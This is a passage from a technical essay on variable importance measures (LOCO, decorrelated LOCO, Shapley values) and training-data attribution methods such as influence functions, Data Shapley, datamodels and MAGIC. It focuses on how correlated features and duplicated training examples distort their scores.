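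*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives the same contrast between the two procedures without favoring either. That neutrality seems right for linear models, where each score accurately measures a different quantity. For flexible models, shuffling also has the problem of extrapolation.

### Taking the correlation out of the score

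Verdinelli and Wasserman consider LOCO's dependence on correlation a defect, because a user could read a score near zero as evidence that the outcome does not depend on the feature. They also reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem. Suppose $d$ features are identical and only the first appears in the formula for $Y$, with coefficient $\beta$. The first feature's LOCO score is 0, and its Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, which is also close to 0 when $d$ is large. If instead the formula includes every feature except the first, the first feature's Shapley value is positive although $Y$ has no functional relationship with it.

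They add that Shapley values average over many submodels that predict badly, and question why a feature's behavior in those submodels should matter. They also see no reason why importance should add up to a fixed total when features interact.

The example of identical features is a weaker objection than it looks. If two columns are always equal, no data can show which of them belongs in the formula, so a method that treats them alike makes no detectable mistake. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept part of this point. They say the importance of a perfectly correlated feature cannot be estimated, and they would rather a method report that than a small number.

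The measure they designed for this purpose is *decorrelated LOCO*, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) introduced in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*. It gives the value that LOCO would have if the feature $W$ were independent of the other features $Z$ while the outcome depended on them as before. In its later, rescaled form it is

$$\psi_D = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(W)} \iint \big(\mu(w,z) - \mu_0(z)\big)^2\, p(w)\,p(z)\,dw\,dz, \qquad \mu_0(z) = \int \mu(w,z)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

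The product $p(w)\,p(z)$ pairs every value of $W$ with every value of $Z$, however rarely they occur together. In a linear model, the result is $\beta^2$ unless $W$ and $Z$ are perfectly correlated. In other models, the calculation requires predictions for pairs absent from the data, the same extrapolation that makes shuffling unreliable. In one of their simulations, one feature was roughly three times the square of another, which left large regions without data, and the estimate was far too small.

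Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction "a Faustian bargain" and recommend a simpler one, which divides the LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features do not predict. For the two thermometers, this gives $0.0975/0.0975 = 1$, the squared coefficient. The simpler correction is exact only for linear models.

Estimation can distort the normalised score even in the linear case. In simulations for *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), the normalised score of the important feature in a linear model fell when its correlation with another feature was 0.8. The fitting method may be the reason, since Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests pull the normalised score towards zero as correlation grows. Their other suggestion, which avoids the division, is to start with one feature, keep adding the most strongly correlated remaining feature to the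 group, and plot the LOCO score of the growing group. A large jump when a particular feature joins suggests that the model could previously use that feature in place of the others in the group.

### Importance for a model and importance in the world

A lender's credit model might use an applicant's postcode even though income and rent would predict repayment equally well without it. The postcode's LOCO score is then near zero, and the lender can correctly conclude that a new model could omit it. But the existing model may still have refused an applicant because of the postcode, and the applicant can only find out through an experiment on that model, without retraining it.

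Two lenders could also have equally accurate models, one based on postcode and the other on income. LOCO gives postcode the same score in both cases, because the best possible prediction depends on the population and the available features, not on what either model learned. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this *population* importance and distinguish it from *algorithmic* importance, which concerns a particular fitted model, and from *causal* importance. Whether moving house would make an applicant more likely to repay is a causal question, and neither refitting nor ablation answers it.

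### An exact copy in the training data

Measuring a training example's exact effect requires refitting the model without it, because the example has already influenced all the weights and can't be blanked out like a feature. During refitting, the model can learn from substitutes in the data what it would have learned from the missing example. For training examples, the value function $v(S)$ is the output of a model trained on the set $S$.

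A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the label of the closest training example. Suppose the new case is at position 5 on a line, with one training example labelled "cat" at position 4 and another labelled "dog" at position 7. The classifier predicts "cat". Deleting the cat example changes the prediction to "dog". If "cat" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0, the cat example's leave-one-out effect is 1.

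If the data also contains an exact copy of the cat example, deleting either one leaves the other at position 4. Each therefore has an effect of 0, but deleting both still changes the prediction. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that leaving out one example removes only the information unique to that example and keeps the information it shares with others.

Most models respond more gradually when a duplicate is removed. A neural network trained on two copies of an example gives it twice the weight, so deleting one copy can make the model slightly less confident.

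### Influence functions

Retraining once per example is impossible for large training sets, so researchers estimate the result. Give each example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training, with 1 for normal inclusion and 0 for removal, and let $f(w)$ be the trained model's output. An *influence function* measures the sensitivity of the output to each weight. As Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) set out in *MAGIC*, it gives the straight-line approximation

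$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=\mathbf{1}}.$$

Removing example $i$ changes its weight $w_i$ from 1 to 0, so the derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$ estimates its leave-one-out effect. If training reaches the single minimum of the total loss, exact copies have the same derivative, because the output $f$ then depends only on their total weight. Networks usually train on small batches in turn, so copies in different batches can have different derivatives.

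A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows what size the estimates have. Each of $k$ copies of an example pulls $\theta$ towards 1 with the loss $(\theta - 1)^2$, and a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ pulls it towards 0. The minimum is at

$$\theta = \frac{k}{k + \lambda}, \qquad \text{and each copy's influence is } \frac{\lambda}{(k+\lambda)^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$ and two copies, $\theta$ is 0.889. Removing one copy lowers it to 0.8, a drop of 0.089, while the influence function predicts a drop of 0.049. Removing both lowers it to 0, but the influence function's predictions for the two copies add up to 0.099, a ninth of the actual drop of 0.889. In general, with $k$ copies the sum is too small by a factor of $1 + k/\lambda$, which is 41 for ten copies.

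The error arises because the estimate assumes that the training loss has the same curvature after the removal as before. While both copies are present, the loss curves steeply around its minimum. Once they are gone, only the weak penalty constrains the parameter, so it moves much further than the estimate predicts. A *one-step Newton* approximation uses the curvature of the loss that remains after the removal, and in this example it is exact.

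Influence functions are accurate only for small changes, and removing a group is a large one. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) used the Newton approximation to study how they behave for groups. The Newton approximation was surprisingly accurate in practice, and the influence estimates correlated with the actual effects of removing groups. Estimates can correlate with the actual effects and still be far off in size. For example, the correlation would be perfect if every estimate were a ninth of the actual effect. But if some groups consist of copies and others do not, the errors differ between groups and the ranking can change too.

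Adding up single scores also affects which examples a search selects. A researcher can look for the most influential set of a given size by scoring every example once and taking the highest, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this ignores all interactions between examples. A large set of copies could then be the main source of a prediction even though none of the copies scores high enough to be selected.

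### Averaging over many training sets

Several methods measure an example's effect across different training sets instead of only the full one. *Data Shapley* and *Data Banzhaf* apply the Shapley and Banzhaf values to training examples. A *datamodel* is a linear model that predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples in its random training subset. *Counterfactual memorization* compares how well two groups of models perform on an example: those trained on random subsets that include it and those trained on random subsets that don't.

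Exact copies show how these methods are related. Suppose any one of $k$ copies is enough for the output, as in the nearest-neighbour example, and each random training set includes every example independently with probability $\alpha$. Adding a copy changes the output only if none of the other $k-1$ copies is already there. Its average effect is therefore

$$(1 - \alpha)^{k-1}.$$

This is the copy's datamodel coefficient if the fit has enough data and no penalty. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches the leave-one-out effect, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, it approaches the add-one-in effect. Data Banzhaf is the case $\alpha = 1/2$. Data Shapley is the average over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, which is $1/k$.

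| Copies | Leave-one-out | Datamodel, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Data Banzhaf | Data Shapley | Datamodel, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Researchers who compare datamodels need to know the subset size, because the same copy can get almost no credit when subsets are large and credit for most of the effect when they are small. Small subsets show a copy's effect better, but the models trained on them may be too poor to resemble the one under study. Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection to bad submodels applies here too.

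Near-duplicates lose less credit than exact duplicates. Suppose example A alone produces the full output of 1, and B, a loose paraphrase of A, alone produces a fraction $s$ of it and adds nothing once A is present. If $\alpha$ is the weight given to the case where the other example is present, A's average effect is $1 - \alpha s$ and B's is $(1-\alpha)s$. With $s = 0.8$, leave-one-out ($\alpha = 1$) gives A 0.2 and B 0, whereas Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf ($\alpha = 1/2$) both give A 0.6 and B 0.4.

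Counterfactual memorization follows the same formula, with the example itself as the test case. If a text has many copies, models trained without one of them have usually been trained on another, so the score is low even if the model can reproduce the text. The score is therefore useful for finding text that a model could only have learned from one document, but misleading as a guide to which text the model is most likely to reproduce. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives an example from GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions and answers. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, the model scored 0.499 on a record with near-duplicates in the training data, 0.086 on one that appeared once and 0.062 on one that was not in the training data. Each score comes from a single record, so the example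 shows only that the pattern can occur.

Leave-one-out needs one training run per example. Datamodels and counterfactual memorization can score every example using one set of models trained on random subsets, so they may need fewer runs for a large dataset, though still many. In-Run Data Shapley, which *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes briefly, avoids retraining by approximating Shapley values with a Taylor expansion during training.

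### When training noise exceeds the effect

Two models trained on the same data usually differ, because training starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order. Suppose the loss on a test question has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing one example changes the average loss by 0.005. To detect this change 80% of the time, an experimenter would need to independently train about 1,570 models with the example and as many without it.

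*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found this problem in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out results was close to 0, because the results varied much more between runs than between removed examples. When averaged over a very large number of runs, the results did differ slightly between removed examples, and the predictions captured those differences. A single failed leave-one-out test is therefore weak evidence that an example had no effect.

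Pairing runs can reduce the noise. For each of 50 random seeds, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one example missing, 2,550 runs in total. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The removed example left a gap in its batch, so later batches did not shift.

Ilyas and Engstrom go further and fix every random choice, so the output depends only on the data. An experimenter can then test how one specific model would have turned out without a given example. The result may not carry over to another model trained on the same data with different random choices.

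### Predicting the effect of removing groups

Until 2025, influence estimates for large neural networks were poor. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training process. For each test example, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. They evaluated MAGIC with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs when the model is retrained without random subsets of its training data. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a Google language model, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

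These results provide only limited evidence about redundancy. Removing a random 1% of the data removes both members of a given pair of copies about once in 10,000 trials, so the test almost never measures what happens when a repeated fact disappears completely. MAGIC also predicts a group's effect by adding the effects of its individual examples, so the predicted interaction between any two examples is always zero. The advantage of adding effects, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), is that one calculation gives predictions for every possible subset. Ilyas and Engstrom report that accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, and they attribute the decline to curvature that a linear prediction cannot capture.

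In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on models with 86 and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full training run of the smaller model, the calculation overflowed and left 45% of the scores unusable. A version that limited the growing numbers produced finite scores, but its LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, close to chance. Over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. The near-perfect LDS results of 2025 came from image training and fine-tuning, and they do not carry over to every full training run.

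Even the accurate scores held for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same text blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across whole data types did recur. The arithmetic data came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and lines of code. Worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were just as common among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was near zero.

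The sum of those scores would suggest that removing all the worked examples makes little difference. Lee and colleagues removed each format in turn, continued training, and counted how many of 200 unseen problems the model solved, averaged over three runs.

| Removed format | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random blocks (control) | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
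| Worked examples | 0 |

The comparison has two weaknesses. The scores came from 100 steps of training, while the deletions covered eight passes through the data. The test problems also had the same format as the worked examples, so part of the collapse may reflect an unfamiliar format. The small losses for words and code are ambiguous too, because both describe the same kind of calculation and either might substitute for the other. Only removing both together would show whether the model needed at least one of them.

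In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied redundancy directly. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and stated each fact in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked those documents above the rest. TRAK, an established method, found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%.

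A low score for one of 50 documents could be a correct estimate of its leave-one-out effect, since 49 others teach the same fact. But part of the decline came from the way the methods calculate scores. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has the gradient

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right token and $L_{\text{log-odds}}$ is the negative log-odds of that token. When the model is 99% sure of a token, the factor $1 - p$ shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth, although it may be the very token that states the fact. The methods then average over the whole document, so less relevant words drown it out. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and kept only the highest-scoring tokens of each document, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The documents had therefore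 left detectable traces in the model, even where the standard scores ranked them among irrelevant text.
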